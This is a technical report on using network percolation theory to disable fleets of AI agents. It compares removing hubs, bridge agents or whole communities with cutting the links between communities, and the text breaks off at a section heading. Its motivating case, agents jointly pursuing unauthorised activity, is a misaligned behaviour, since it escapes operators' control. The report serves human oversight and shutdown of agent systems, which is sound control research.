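# Shutting down a fleet of AI agents: removing hubs compared with removing or isolating communities

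## What does it mean to disable a fleet of agents, and what does percolation measure?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, editing files or handing part of a job to another agent. An agent fleet is a set of agents that exchange messages or tasks, whether or not they have the same operator. People may want to disable a fleet because it malfunctions, an attacker controls it, or its agents are jointly doing something that nobody authorised. In network science, a fleet is modelled as a graph whose nodes are the agents and whose links are the connections between them. Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, describes how a graph breaks into disconnected pieces as nodes or links are removed.

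The simplest rule for breaking a graph is to remove its best-connected nodes, the hubs. Another approach uses the graph's communities, which are groups of nodes connected mostly to each other. The two approaches are hard to compare because "targeting communities" and "disabled" can each mean several things.

### A small fleet drawn as a graph

In a fleet's interaction graph, each node is an agent and a link joins two agents that communicate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-agent example. Agent A, the orchestrator, delegates the data collection for a financial report to agent B. Agent C extracts figures from company filings, agent D analyses the trends, and A assembles the result. None of the four could have produced the report alone.

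The definitions are easier to explain with a slightly larger fleet of fourteen agents in two teams of seven. In one team, an orchestrator, A, exchanges messages with six workers, B to G. The workers also pass drafts around a ring, from B to C, C to D and so on up to G, then back to B. The other team has the same structure, with H as orchestrator and I to N as workers. A single link between workers G and I connects the teams, for a total of 25 links.

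An agent's degree is the number of links it has. A and H have degree 6, G and I have degree 4, and the other ten workers have degree 3. A hub is a node with far more links than most, so A and H are the hubs here, though mild ones. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2024) describes real networks as usually much more uneven, with a few hubs and many nodes that have only a few links.

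A node's betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. If a pair of nodes has several shortest paths, they split that pair's weight equally. Worker G lies on the shortest paths for about 54% of the pairs of other agents, because every message from one team to the other has to go through it. Orchestrator A has more links, but its figure is about 26%. Artime and colleagues also note that the crucial nodes in real networks sometimes have few connections but sit in strategic places.

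These numbers mean little until someone defines what counts as an agent and what counts as a link. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, warn that a file listing only links silently drops isolated nodes, which makes a network look better connected than it is. A log of messages between agents has the same defect, because it omits any agent that runs without communicating with others.

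### Communities and modularity

A community (or module) is a group of nodes with many links among themselves and few to other nodes. An agent's degree is the sum of its internal degree, which counts links inside its own community, and its external degree, which counts links to other communities. *Measuring Node Contribution to Community Structure with Modularity Vitality* (Magelinski, Bartulovic and Carley, 2020) defines both formally. Worker G has internal degree 3 and external degree 1. A bridge node has at least one link to another community, so G and I are the only bridge nodes in the example.

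The usual measure of how strongly a network divides into communities is modularity, written Q. Few links between groups are not enough to show that the groups mean anything. As Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argues, there must be fewer than chance would give. If links fell at random but every node kept its degree, the expected number of links between nodes i and j would be kᵢkⱼ/2m, where kᵢ and kⱼ are their degrees and m is the total number of links. Modularity adds up the difference between actual and expected links over all pairs in the same community:

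Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if a link joins i and j and 0 if not, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if the two nodes share a community and 0 if not. The original version, from Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, is easier to work out by hand:

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here i runs over communities, eᵢᵢ is the share of links inside community i, and aᵢ is the share of link ends attached to it. In the fourteen-agent fleet, each team contains 12 of the 25 links, or 0.48, and half of the link ends, so Q = 2 × (0.48 − 0.25) = 0.46. Q is 0 when communities have no more internal links than expected by chance, and Newman and Girvan report that it usually falls between 0.3 and 0.7 in networks with real communities.

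Communities in this sense come from the pattern of links and need not match an organisation chart. Musciotto and Miccichè (2022), in *Exploring the landscape of community-based dismantling strategies*, analysed the emails of about a thousand researchers at a European institution. The institution's 42 departments were a poorer guide to breaking up the email network than the eight or so communities that an algorithm found in the emails. Agents in the same community may likewise have different owners, and each owner can switch off only their own agents.

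### What percolation measures

A percolation experiment removes nodes or links by some rule and records, after each removal, how much of the network remains connected. The standard measure is the number of nodes in the largest component (the largest set of nodes still connected by paths) divided by the number in the original network. Hu and colleagues insist on this denominator. Otherwise, three surviving agents that can still reach one another would count as a fully intact fleet.

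Their test case is a star of five nodes, equivalent to an orchestrator and four workers that never communicate with each other. Removing the hub reduces the largest component from 1 to 0.2. In the fourteen-agent fleet, however, removing both orchestrators leaves the twelve workers connected through their rings and the link between G and I, so the largest component is 0.86. Removing only G instead reduces it to 0.5.

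As nodes are removed from a very large network, it often reaches a sharp threshold. Before that point, a giant component holds a fixed share of the nodes, however big the network is, and afterward only small fragments remain. The critical removal fraction is the fraction of nodes whose removal destroys the giant component, and it depends on both the network and the order of removal.

Because a real fleet is finite, someone has to choose how small the largest surviving component must be. *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem, known as dismantling, as finding the fewest nodes whose removal shrinks the largest component to at most a set share of the original network. Its benchmark uses a target of 10%. Hu and colleagues report both 1% and 10%, and Artime and colleagues find no consensus, also listing 18% and 80% among the targets in use. Musciotto and Miccichè set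 no target size and instead place the threshold where the second-largest component peaks in size. In a fleet of 100 agents, a 1% target means that no two survivors can communicate, while a 10% target allows groups of up to ten. Two papers can therefore give different thresholds for the same network because they define the threshold differently.

Nobody has an efficient exact method for dismantling a network. Artime and colleagues calculate that an exhaustive search would have to test about 10¹⁵ combinations for a network of only 50 nodes. Removing hubs and removing bridge nodes are therefore both rules of thumb.

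Papers also report thresholds in two opposite ways. Some give the fraction of nodes kept at the point of collapse, called the critical occupation probability p_c, and others give the fraction removed, which is 1 − p_c. A high threshold means a fragile network under the first convention and a robust one under the second. *Resilience of modular complex networks* (Shai, Kenett and colleagues, 2014), which studies the removal of bridge nodes, uses the first. It gives a p_c of about 0.34 in one case, which means that about 66% of all nodes have been removed at collapse. The meaning of q also varies between papers. In Shai and colleagues' notation, q is the fraction of bridge nodes kept, so q_c = 0 means that every bridge node has to be removed. In Musciotto and Miccichè's notation, q_c is the fraction of all nodes removed. From here on, this report gives every threshold as a fraction removed,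 converted where necessary.

### Three meanings of "disabled"

The person giving the order may want the agents to stop running, which percolation does not measure. Cutting the link between G and I halves the largest component, but all fourteen agents keep running.

The aim may instead be to stop the agents from coordinating, since agents that cannot reach one another cannot divide up a task. Artime and colleagues state the assumption behind this approach, which is that a system must at least be globally connected to function. That assumption suits a fleet that can do harm only by working together as a whole, but it suits poorly a fleet in which a few agents are enough. The financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' example took four agents. In a fleet of 1,000, a 10% target allows a connected component of 100 agents, enough for 25 such teams. The target should be smaller than the smallest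 group that could do the harm. Setting it requires knowledge of the task, because the graph does not show how many agents the harm would take.

The third aim is to stop something from spreading, such as a malicious instruction, a corrupted file or a failure. If the graph includes every route, nothing can spread beyond the component where it starts, so that component's size is an upper limit on the spread. The actual spread may be much smaller. *Recursive Governance* (2026) traces a single failure through a system of 17 agents, some of which depend on others' output. The failure blocked six other agents and left ten fully operational. It travelled only from agents to their dependents, and an undirected graph doesn't show that direction.

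Percolation is therefore a fair first measure for coordination and spread, but it isn't enough on its own. Hu and colleagues list nine common errors, one of which is drawing conclusions about service performance from a structural result without a model of what flows through the network.

### Four interventions and three ways to count their cost

This section distinguishes four interventions. Hub removal stops the agents with the most links first. Bridge removal stops agents that link communities. Community removal stops every agent in a chosen community. Community isolation cuts the links between communities but leaves every agent running. They compare as follows in the fourteen-agent fleet.

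| Intervention | Action in the example | Agents removed | Links lost | Commands issued | Largest component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hub removal | Stop A and H | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Bridge removal | Stop G | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Community removal | Stop A to G | 7 | 13 | 1 to 7 | 0.50 |
| Community isolation | Cut the link G–I | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The example's design favours bridge removal, because the hubs have no links outside their teams and the rings hold each team together without the hubs. Without the rings, stopping A and H would leave nothing larger than the pair G and I. If the rings stayed but the link between the teams ran from A to H, stopping A alone would reduce the largest component to 0.5, and hub removal and bridge removal would be the same.

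Most research on "community-based" attacks is about bridge removal. *Complex networks vulnerability to module-based attacks* (Requião da Cunha, González-Avella and Gonçalves, 2015) deletes the nodes that connect different modules, in order of betweenness. It also tests a version that deletes the connecting links, which amounts to community isolation. Musciotto and Miccichè's "community-based" strategy finds the largest community, removes the node in it with the most links to other communities, recomputes the communities and repeats. Neither method is designed to stop a whole community, and few experiments test that. *Cascading failures in anisotropic interdependent networks of spatial modular structures* (2021) does, by measuring how much of a network still functions after one entire community is removed. A finding that community-based attacks beat hub attacks is therefore usually not evidence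 that shutting down whole communities would beat them too.

Most studies measure an intervention by the number of nodes it removes, which here means agents, but removing a few nodes can remove many links. In one experiment on a large Twitter network, Magelinski and colleagues removed 2% of the nodes and lost 45% of the links with them, which is a large loss if those links carry useful traffic. Attacks can also target links directly. Hu and colleagues describe these attacks as less effective for the same resources on networks with strong hubs, but harder to detect and repair.

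Some removals also take more effort or money than others. Artime and colleagues point out that "removing a node" stands for some real action, such as a vaccination, an arrest or the shutdown of a server. The plan with the fewest removals may therefore not be the easiest or cheapest to carry out. However, different plans can work about equally well. Musciotto and Miccichè ran their method 30 times on a network of 34,784 film actors, and the critical removal fraction stayed close to 8.7% even though the runs picked partly different actors. An operator who cannot reach one agent may be able to stop another instead with nearly the same effect.

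The number of commands issued is a separate measure, because one command may stop one agent or thousands. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. Four had no documented stop option even though they act autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only choice was to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. Nobody can stop G alone on such a platform, because the smallest available command stops everything the customer runs there. Stopping G would then take few commands but might disable a very large number of agents.

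### When the graph matters

An operator who can stop every agent at once doesn't need a graph of their connections, because one command ends their activity, their coordination and any further spread among them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that switching off is a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure. Shutdown is harder when the activity involves several systems, crosses organisational boundaries or supports essential services.

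When a fleet crosses organisational boundaries, its agents have many owners, and no single person can stop them all. Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility in large multi-agent systems is so dispersed that centralised oversight may not be possible. Each owner can still stop its own agents, and the graph helps to decide which owners to call first.

The order of stops also matters when commands are scarce or slow. If each one takes an hour to authorise, the state of the fleet after the third command may matter more than its state after the thirtieth. Two plans can reach the same target after the same number of removals but differ a good deal in how much of the network stays connected along the way. To capture this, Hu and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, track the size of the largest component as removals proceed and measure the area under that curve.

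Finally, the agents may be doing useful work, in which case a global stop is available but nobody wants to use it. Interventions that leave the same largest component can then differ in how much work they interrupt. In the fourteen-agent fleet, three interventions reduce the largest component to 0.5 of the fleet: one stops seven agents, one stops a single agent, and one, cutting the link between G and I, stops none. Cutting the link disrupts the fleet's users least, but it leaves two teams of seven at work, which is acceptable only if neither team can do the harm by itself.

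## When does removing bridge nodes beat removing hubs?

Removing bridge nodes breaks up a fleet with fewer stops than removing hubs when few links cross between communities and the agents holding those links are not hubs themselves. As crossing links become more common, so do bridge nodes, until stopping them all means stopping most of the fleet. Percolation theory gives a rough estimate of the point at which hub removal starts to need fewer stops. The calculation starts with hubs because the effect of removing them from a random network depends only on the agents' degrees.

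### The condition for a giant component

Suppose a message travels along a random link from one agent to another. If the receiving agent has no other links, the message can go no further. A giant component exists only if agents reached this way have, on average, more than one other link, and so more than two in total.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, turned this into a condition on degrees. A random link is more likely to end at a well-connected agent: an agent with ten links is ten times as likely to be there as an agent with one. Let P(k) be the share of nodes with degree k, and let angle brackets denote a mean over all nodes. The chance of arriving at a node with degree k is then kP(k)/⟨k⟩, the mean degree of the nodes at the ends of links is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, and a giant component exists when

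κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ > 2

Molloy and Reed had reached the same condition in 1995 by a different method. It assumes that loops are rare, so following a link nearly always leads to a new node.

Now stop a fraction f of the agents at random. Each surviving agent loses each of its links with probability f, and the ratio falls from κ to (1 − f)κ + f. Setting this equal to 2 gives the critical removal fraction for random failure:

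f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In the simplest random network, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, so degrees follow a Poisson distribution clustered around the mean, and κ equals ⟨k⟩ + 1. The threshold becomes 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, so a Poisson network with a mean degree of 4 keeps a giant component until 75% of its nodes are removed.

### Why heavy-tailed networks survive random loss but not hub removal

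Many real networks have a heavy-tailed degree distribution, meaning that a few nodes have far more links than most. The usual model is a power law, where P(k), the fraction of nodes with degree k, is proportional to k^(−τ). Such networks are called scale-free, and a smaller τ means bigger hubs.

Because κ depends on the square of the degree, a few big hubs can make it very large. Cohen and colleagues showed that if τ is below 3, κ grows without limit as the network grows, and the random-failure threshold approaches 100%. They took τ to be about 2.5 for the Internet, which makes κ roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With more than a million nodes, κ is about 100, and over 99% of the nodes have to fail at random before the network falls apart. An agent fleet would usually be much smaller, but even with 1,000 nodes the same formula gives a threshold of about 89%. When τ was 3.5, Cohen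 and colleagues' simulated networks collapsed when about half the nodes had failed.

Hubs protect a network from random loss because random loss mostly hits nodes with few links, but this protection disappears if someone removes the hubs first. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated a Poisson network and a scale-free network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the scale-free network, losing a random 5% of nodes did not change the average distance between nodes, but losing the best-connected 5% doubled it. Under hub removal, the scale-free network broke up after losing about 18% of its nodes and the Poisson network after losing about 28%. Two real networks with heavier-tailed link distributions broke up sooner, a 6,209-node map of the Internet at about 3% and a sample of 325,729 web pages at 6.7%.

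*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) explained why. Removing hubs lowers the highest degree left in the network, which reduces κ. It also removes links from the surviving nodes, which has the same effect as random failure. This second effect is large because, with an exponent of 2.5, the best-connected 1% of nodes hold about 22% of all link ends.

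Together, the two effects give a finite threshold for every exponent above 2. With an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, the equation from Cohen and colleagues gives a critical removal fraction of about 5.6%, even though this type of network can survive the random loss of almost all its nodes. They point out that the result is sensitive to the nodes with the fewest links. If every node has at least two links, the same equation gives about 20%. Fleets whose workers exchange messages with each other as well as with an orchestrator should therefore hold together much better than fleets where many workers have only one link.

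Communication also gets worse before the network fragments. Far from the fragmentation threshold, the distance between two nodes grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Cohen and colleagues found that near the threshold, it grows with the square root of the largest component's size. Agents that can still reach each other may therefore need many more relays.

### A condition for any rule based on degree

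Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000), in *Network robustness and fragility*, solved the problem for any removal rule that depends on degree. Let φ_k be the fraction of degree-k nodes that the rule leaves running, and let u be the probability that a random link does not lead into the giant component. A link can fail to lead there in two ways: the node at its end has gone, or the node is running but none of its other links leads there either. This gives an equation for u in terms of itself:

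u = 1 − F(1) + F(u), where F(x) = Σ k P(k) φ_k x^(k−1) / ⟨k⟩

The giant component disappears when u = 1 becomes the only solution. Artime and colleagues give the corresponding condition on the slope of F, which in this notation is

Σ k(k − 1) P(k) φ_k / ⟨k⟩ = 1

The left side is the average number of onward links at the end of a random link, counting only nodes that are still running. If φ_k is the same for every degree, the condition reduces to the random-failure formula. For hub removal, φ_k is 1 for degrees up to some cutoff and 0 above it.

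Callaway and colleagues found that when the distribution of links has an exponent of 2.7, removing the 1% of nodes with the most links is enough to break up the giant component. That 1% includes every node with more than about ten links. The researchers used the result to show that both sides were right in a disagreement about whether such networks are fragile. Albert and colleagues had stressed how few nodes an attacker must remove, while Broder and colleagues, studying the web, had stressed how low the cutoff in links must be. In a fleet of 5,000 agents with this distribution, an operator would have to stop only about 50, but stopping only those with more than 20 links would leave a giant component.

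This condition doesn't include communities, so it gives the same threshold for any two fleets with the same degrees, even if one consists of tightly connected teams with a few links between them and the other has no teams.

### A model with communities

*Critical tipping point distinguishing two types of transitions in modular network structures* (Shai, Kenett and colleagues, 2015) extended the theory to networks with communities. Its basic model has m communities of equal size. (In the formula for modularity, m stood for the number of links.) Two nodes are linked with one probability if they are in the same community and another, usually much lower, if they are not. The numbers of internal and external links per node therefore follow Poisson distributions with means k_int and k_ext. If the ratio between the two probabilities stays fixed, dividing the same network into more communities turns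 internal links into external ones.

Under random failure, the communities make no difference. Shai and colleagues' condition for the giant component to appear can be factorised as

(1 − k_int − k_ext)(1 − k_int + k_ext/(m − 1)) = 0

As links are added, the component appears when the first factor reaches zero, at a total mean degree of 1. This is the usual condition for a Poisson network, and it does not depend on m. A fleet split into twenty teams and a fleet with no teams therefore withstand random loss equally well if their agents have the same average number of links.

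Bridge removal gives a different result. A node has no external links with probability e^(−k_ext), so bridge nodes make up a share 1 − e^(−k_ext) of the network. The attack removes them in random order and leaves all other nodes alone. If q is the fraction of bridge nodes still running, the giant component disappears at the positive solution of

a q² + b q + c = 0

with

- a = k_int k_ext e^(−k_ext)
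- b = k_int + k_ext − k_int e^(−k_ext) − k_int k_ext e^(−k_ext)
- c = k_int e^(−k_ext) − 1

(The 2014 preprint leaves k_int out of the last term of b, so anyone redoing the calculation should use the published version.)

The sign of c determines what happens. Once every bridge node has gone, each remaining node has on average k_int e^(−k_ext) links left, all of them internal. If that number is above 1, c is positive, the equation has no positive solution, and each community still holds together internally. If it is below 1, the communities crumble before the last bridge node goes. The boundary is at c = 0:

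k_ext = ln(k_int)

When the mean internal degree is 2, the boundary is at a mean external degree of 0.693, the value Shai and colleagues report. Denser communities can have more external links before they cross the boundary, which is at about 1.6 for an internal degree of 5 and 2.3 for 10.

Below the boundary, an operator must remove every bridge node to separate the communities. The largest component stays large during the removals, then shrinks suddenly when the communities separate. An operator who stopped 90% of the bridge nodes in such a fleet might see little effect, because the remaining 10% would still connect the communities.

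Above the boundary, removing some of the bridge nodes is enough to break up the network, and the largest component shrinks gradually. So many nodes have links to other communities that the bridge nodes also hold each community together. As the number of communities grows, the threshold approaches the one for random failure.

Communities just below the boundary lose most of their nodes under bridge removal. Shai and colleagues simulated networks of 600,000 nodes with a mean degree of 4, including some with four communities that lay slightly below the boundary. When bridge removal had reduced the largest component to 10% of the network, the communities still in it had kept 14.6% of their original nodes, compared with 10% under random failure. Shai and colleagues call these communities "almost intact", which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 85%. The description fits fleets much further below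 the boundary.

### Bridge removal and hub removal in the same model

Even below the boundary, bridge removal may require shutting down more agents than hub removal. Shai and colleagues compared bridge removal with random failure, and they cite other work that found hub removal more efficient unless communities are dense or few nodes fail for other reasons. Callaway and colleagues' condition gives the threshold for hub removal in the same model. Hub removal depends only on each agent's total degree, which is Poisson because it is the sum of two independent Poisson numbers. The threshold is therefore the same as in a Poisson network without communities.

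When the total mean degree is 4, destroying the largest component by removing hubs requires removing about 36% of agents, regardless of how links are divided between those within communities and those between them. Shrinking the component to 10% of the fleet requires removing about 35%. Bridge removal compares as follows.

| Mean external degree | Links between communities | Agents stopped by bridge removal | Share of each community still connected afterward |
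| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2.5% | 10% | 88% |
| 0.45 | 11% | 36% | 55% |
| 1.07 | 27% | 66% | 0% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 67% | 0% |

Bridge removal and hub removal take the same number of stops at a mean external degree of about 0.45, when roughly one link in nine crosses between communities. Below that, bridge removal takes fewer. The boundary between abrupt and gradual breaks is at 1.07, where bridge removal takes nearly twice as many stops as hub removal. Between the two values, bridge removal would separate the communities neatly, but hub removal would break up the fleet with fewer stops.

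Denser fleets favour bridge removal because hub removal has to cut the extra internal links, which add no bridge nodes. Doubling the total mean degree to 8 raises the hub-removal threshold to about 65% and the break-even external degree to about 1.04.

Either method could do better than these figures. Hub removal improves if the operator recalculates degrees after every stop. Callaway and colleagues note that Albert and colleagues did this. Albert and colleagues' Poisson network, also with a mean degree of 4, broke up at 28% instead of 36%. Bridge removal improves if the operator stops only one agent at the end of each crossing link. In the fourteen-agent fleet, that means stopping G but not I. Shai and colleagues' model has k_ext/2 crossing links per agent, so this rule stops at most a fraction k_ext/2 of the fleet. At an external degree of 0.45, that is at most 22%. The rule beats the 36%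 for hub removal at external degrees up to at least 0.72, and the 28% for recalculated hub removal up to at least 0.56.

At its threshold, hub removal leaves only small fragments. In the top row of the table, bridge removal leaves 88% of each community's agents connected to one another, so with five communities the largest component is still about 18% of the original fleet. Bridge removal can meet a 10% target only if the fleet has enough communities and none of them is too large. If a single community is big enough to do the harm, hub removal may be the only one of the two methods that helps.

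The comparison is harder when communities have heavy-tailed degree distributions. When Shai and colleagues studied ten scale-free communities with a mean internal degree of 2, the boundary moved from an external degree of 0.69 to 1.47 with a degree exponent of 3.5, and to 4.11 with an exponent of 2.5. These communities are hard to break from inside by removing bridge nodes at random. They also have fewer bridge nodes for the same number of external links, because more of their nodes have very few links. Shai and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks might be highly vulnerable to bridge removal, but they do not calculate whether it needs fewer removals than hub removal. Scale-free networks are also highly vulnerable to hub removal, and removing a few percent of nodes is sometimes enough.

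### Why hub rankings waste removals

The model assumes that every community has hubs and that these hubs have their share of external links. In a real fleet, the best-connected agents may have no external links, like the orchestrators A and H. *Immunization of networks with community structure* (Masuda, 2009) explains why ranking nodes by degree, or by the more sophisticated eigenvector centrality, wastes removals in such networks.

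Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. Restrepo, Ott and Hunt had used it to decide which node to remove next. A network can be written as a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair, and the largest eigenvalue of that matrix measures how quickly something passed from neighbour to neighbour would multiply. In networks with few triangles, a large component exists if the eigenvalue is above 1. Restrepo and colleagues therefore removed whichever node would lower the eigenvalue most, which is approximately the one with the highest eigenvector centrality, then recalculated and repeated.

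Masuda tested the logic on an artificial network of equal-sized communities, where every node is linked to all the others in its community and has only a small chance of a link to any node outside it. As that chance approaches zero, the largest eigenvalue approaches the number of nodes in one community minus 1, so it stays far above 1 even when no component extends beyond a single community. In a fleet of 50 such teams of 20 agents, the eigenvalue would be 19 when the largest component held only 2% of the fleet. An operator following the ranking would keep stopping agents inside teams that were already cut off. Masuda's argument also applies to degree, since a hub can hold its own community together without helping to connect it to others.

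His remedy is to rank nodes by their role in a coarser network. It works in steps:

1. Divide the network into communities with a standard algorithm.
2. Draw a coarse network in which each community is one node, and give each link a weight equal to the number of original links between the two communities. Ignore internal links.
3. Calculate each community's eigenvector centrality in the coarse network.
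4. Score each original node, remove the one with the highest score, and update the coarse network. Repeat until no links between communities remain.

For a node in a large community, the score is approximately

2 × (centrality of its own community) × Σ (links to another community × centrality of that community)

A node scores highly if it joins its own community to others and those communities are important to the coarse network. Nodes without external links score zero, however many internal links they have. In the fourteen-agent fleet, G and I tie for first, and the other twelve agents, including both orchestrators, score zero.

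Masuda's method relies on community structure, and he found no gain over existing methods in networks without real communities. The method also doesn't specify which nodes to remove once the communities have separated, so he then switched to removing nodes by internal degree, a choice he describes as heuristic. At that point the largest component is whatever remains of the largest community, so a community-detection algorithm that finds many small communities may leave a smaller one than an algorithm that finds a few big ones.

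Betweenness, on which worker G scored so highly, also tends to identify bridge nodes, and calculating it doesn't require a community map. Shai and colleagues simulated networks of 100,000 nodes in ten communities and found that bridge nodes had much higher average betweenness than other nodes. Masuda found that removing the node with the highest betweenness, and recalculating after each removal, beat his own method on artificial networks with communities. The drawback is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Masuda used the betweenness method on networks of 5,000 nodes but judged it impractical for the real networks he studied, which had 10,680 or more. The extra computing is unlikely to be an obstacle for a fleet of a few thousand agents.

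### When a few agents hold all the external links

Shai and colleagues' model spreads external links at random over the whole network, but a real fleet might route all its outside traffic through a few gateway agents. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Resilience of networks with community structure behaves as if under an external field*, argue that it is common for only some nodes to have external links. For example, only some airports have the long runways and customs facilities that international flights need, but adding another international route at those airports costs little.

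Bridge removal requires removing far fewer agents when the external links are concentrated on a few of them, because the number removed depends on how many agents hold external links, not on how many links they hold. In a fleet with a total mean degree of 4 and a mean external degree of 0.45, bridge removal takes out 36% of the agents if the external links are spread at random, but at most 5% if 5% of the agents hold all of them. Each of those agents then has about nine external links in addition to its internal ones, and most agents with ten or more links are bridge nodes. Hub removal would therefore find nearly the same agents without any knowledge of the communities. Bridge removal has a clear advantage over hub removal only when the bridge nodes are few and have ordinary degrees, which requires that few links cross between communities.

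Dong and colleagues took two Poisson communities, let a fraction r of the nodes hold external links, and removed nodes at random. On its own, a community with a mean degree of 4 loses its giant component when 75% of its nodes are gone. Their main result is that with any bridge nodes at all, even a small number, some of the giant component remained at that point.

They compare the links between communities to a weak external magnetic field acting on a magnet. A heated magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature, but the field preserves some of it. Two exponents describe how strongly the links act.

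The first exponent, δ, describes how much of the giant component remains at the single-community threshold. This amount is proportional to r^(1/δ). For Poisson communities δ is 2, so the amount is proportional to the square root of r, and cutting the number of bridge nodes to a hundredth reduces what remains only to a tenth. The second exponent, γ, describes how much difference one more bridge node makes. For Poisson communities γ is 1, so that difference is about ten times as large one percentage point from the threshold as it is ten points away.

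When the degree distribution has a heavier tail, δ is closer to 1 (1.06 for a degree exponent of 2.8), so the size of the remaining component is nearly proportional to the number of bridge nodes. Dong and colleagues found similar values of δ for pairs of communities from two real co-authorship networks, although they themselves added the links between the communities.

The result suggests that an operator who has almost broken up every team in a fleet by other means should look for the remaining bridge nodes, because each one matters most at that point. This is an inference, since Dong and colleagues studied only random removal. Their simulations also kept the number of external links fixed while varying r. With 100 million nodes in each community and r at 0.01%, each bridge node had about 10,000 external links, compared with four internal links for an average node, so hub removal would have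 removed the bridge nodes first. The results may not apply to bridge nodes with only one or two external links each.

### Where the theory stops

All these thresholds describe very large random networks in which short loops are rare, but teams of agents may have many. In the fourteen-agent fleet, each orchestrator forms a triangle with every pair of neighbouring workers. According to Artime and colleagues, triangles can make a network more or less robust, depending on how many there are and how researchers define them. Links between hubs more clearly increase robustness, by creating a redundant core that helps the network survive both random failure and hub removal. A fleet whose orchestrators message each other would therefore probably withstand more removals than the thresholds predict. A small fleet also has no sharp threshold, and its communities may disconnect one at a time.

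The formulas also describe an average over all networks with the same degrees, but an operator has one particular fleet. For a single network, Artime and colleagues recommend message-passing methods, which calculate the probability that each link leads into the giant component. These methods often estimate the threshold better than formulas based on degrees alone.

Shai and colleagues found the same threshold when communities differed in size, because in their model a node's average number of internal and external links does not depend on the size of its community. Real fleets probably don't meet that assumption. One team may have a single link to the rest of the fleet while another has hundreds, and k_ext then describes neither team well. Masuda's scores account for such differences, but they only give an order of removal and don't predict how many removals will be needed.

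Bridge removal also requires more information than hub removal. An operator can find hubs by counting each agent's links, but finding bridge nodes requires knowing which community each agent belongs to and which links cross between communities. Masuda calls this need for a global map an important limitation of his method. Links missing from the map do the most harm in fleets where bridge removal should work best. For example, if two teams have only three links between them and the map shows two, stopping every known bridge node can leave the teams connected through the third.

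## What happens if whole communities are stopped or cut off?

Breaking up a fleet by stopping whole communities can require stopping more agents than any other method, including stopping agents at random. It may still take the fewest commands, and it leaves the fewest agents running. Cutting the links between communities stops no agents and splits the fleet into teams that keep working.

### Ten communities of a thousand agents

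Suppose a fleet of 10,000 agents has ten communities of 1,000, with links placed at random as in Shai and colleagues' model. Each agent has an average of 4 links within its community and 0.5 links to other communities. The fleet then has 20,000 internal links and 2,500 external ones, or about 56 external links between each pair of communities. Before any agents are stopped or cut off, the largest connected component holds about 99% of them.

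The total mean degree is 4.5, so random removal destroys the giant component once about 78% of the agents (1 − 1/4.5) are gone. Hub removal needs about 42%. By Callaway and colleagues' condition, the operator has to stop every agent with six or more links, which is 30% of the fleet, and 71% of the agents with exactly five, which is another 12%. In a fleet of this size, the largest fragment left at either threshold could still contain a few hundred agents.

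At a mean external degree of 0.5, 39.3% of the agents are bridge nodes. That degree is well below the boundary of ln 4 (about 1.39), so the operator has to stop all 3,930 bridge nodes to separate the communities. Each community keeps about 607 agents with a mean internal degree of 2.43, and 88% of those are still connected to one another, so the largest piece has about 535 agents.

Almost all of that effect comes at the end. After the operator has stopped 90% of the bridge nodes, only about 25 external links still connect running agents, but they usually keep about 5,800 agents in the largest component.

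### Stopping one agent per external link

Stopping the agent at one end of each external link would take at most 2,500 stops, or 25% of the fleet. Some agents have several external links, so a well-chosen set needs fewer stops. Graph theorists call the smallest set that includes at least one end of every link a minimum vertex cover.

Hartmann and Weigt, in *Statistical mechanics perspective on the phase transition in vertex covering*, derived the size of this set for sparse random graphs. If c is the mean degree, counting only external links here, the set contains a fraction

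x = 1 − [2W(c) + W(c)²] / 2c

of the agents, where W is Lambert's function, the solution of W(c)e^(W(c)) = c. (Hartmann and Weigt's own c is the number of links per node, which is half as large.) W(0.5) is 0.352, which gives x = 0.173. The operator needs to stop about 1,730 agents, fewer than half of the bridge nodes. Each community keeps about 827 agents, and the largest piece has about 790, or 8% of the fleet.

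Hartmann and Weigt derived the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't mathematically rigorous. *Vertex-cover in random graphs with small connectivity* contains a proof of the formula, but only for mean degrees below 1/e, or about 0.37, and this fleet's is higher. *Minimal vertex covers on finite-connectivity random graphs* cites a later proof for every mean degree below 1, which includes this fleet's.

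Finding the set is hard in general but easy here. With a mean external degree of 0.5, the external links form small trees, and a method called leaf removal works through them:

1. Find an agent with exactly one remaining external link.
2. Stop the agent at the other end of that link.
3. Delete the links this cuts, and repeat until no external links remain.

According to *Core percolation in random graphs*, leaf removal finds a minimum set of agents to stop on random graphs with a mean degree below e, about 2.72, in time proportional to the number of nodes. The more obvious method, stopping the agent with the most external links first, can take more stops than necessary. Suppose agent X has external links to three agents, and each of those has one more external link to an agent with no other external links. Stopping X first leaves three separate links, so this method takes four stops. Leaf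 removal stops only the three agents in the middle.

### Cutting the links or stopping the communities

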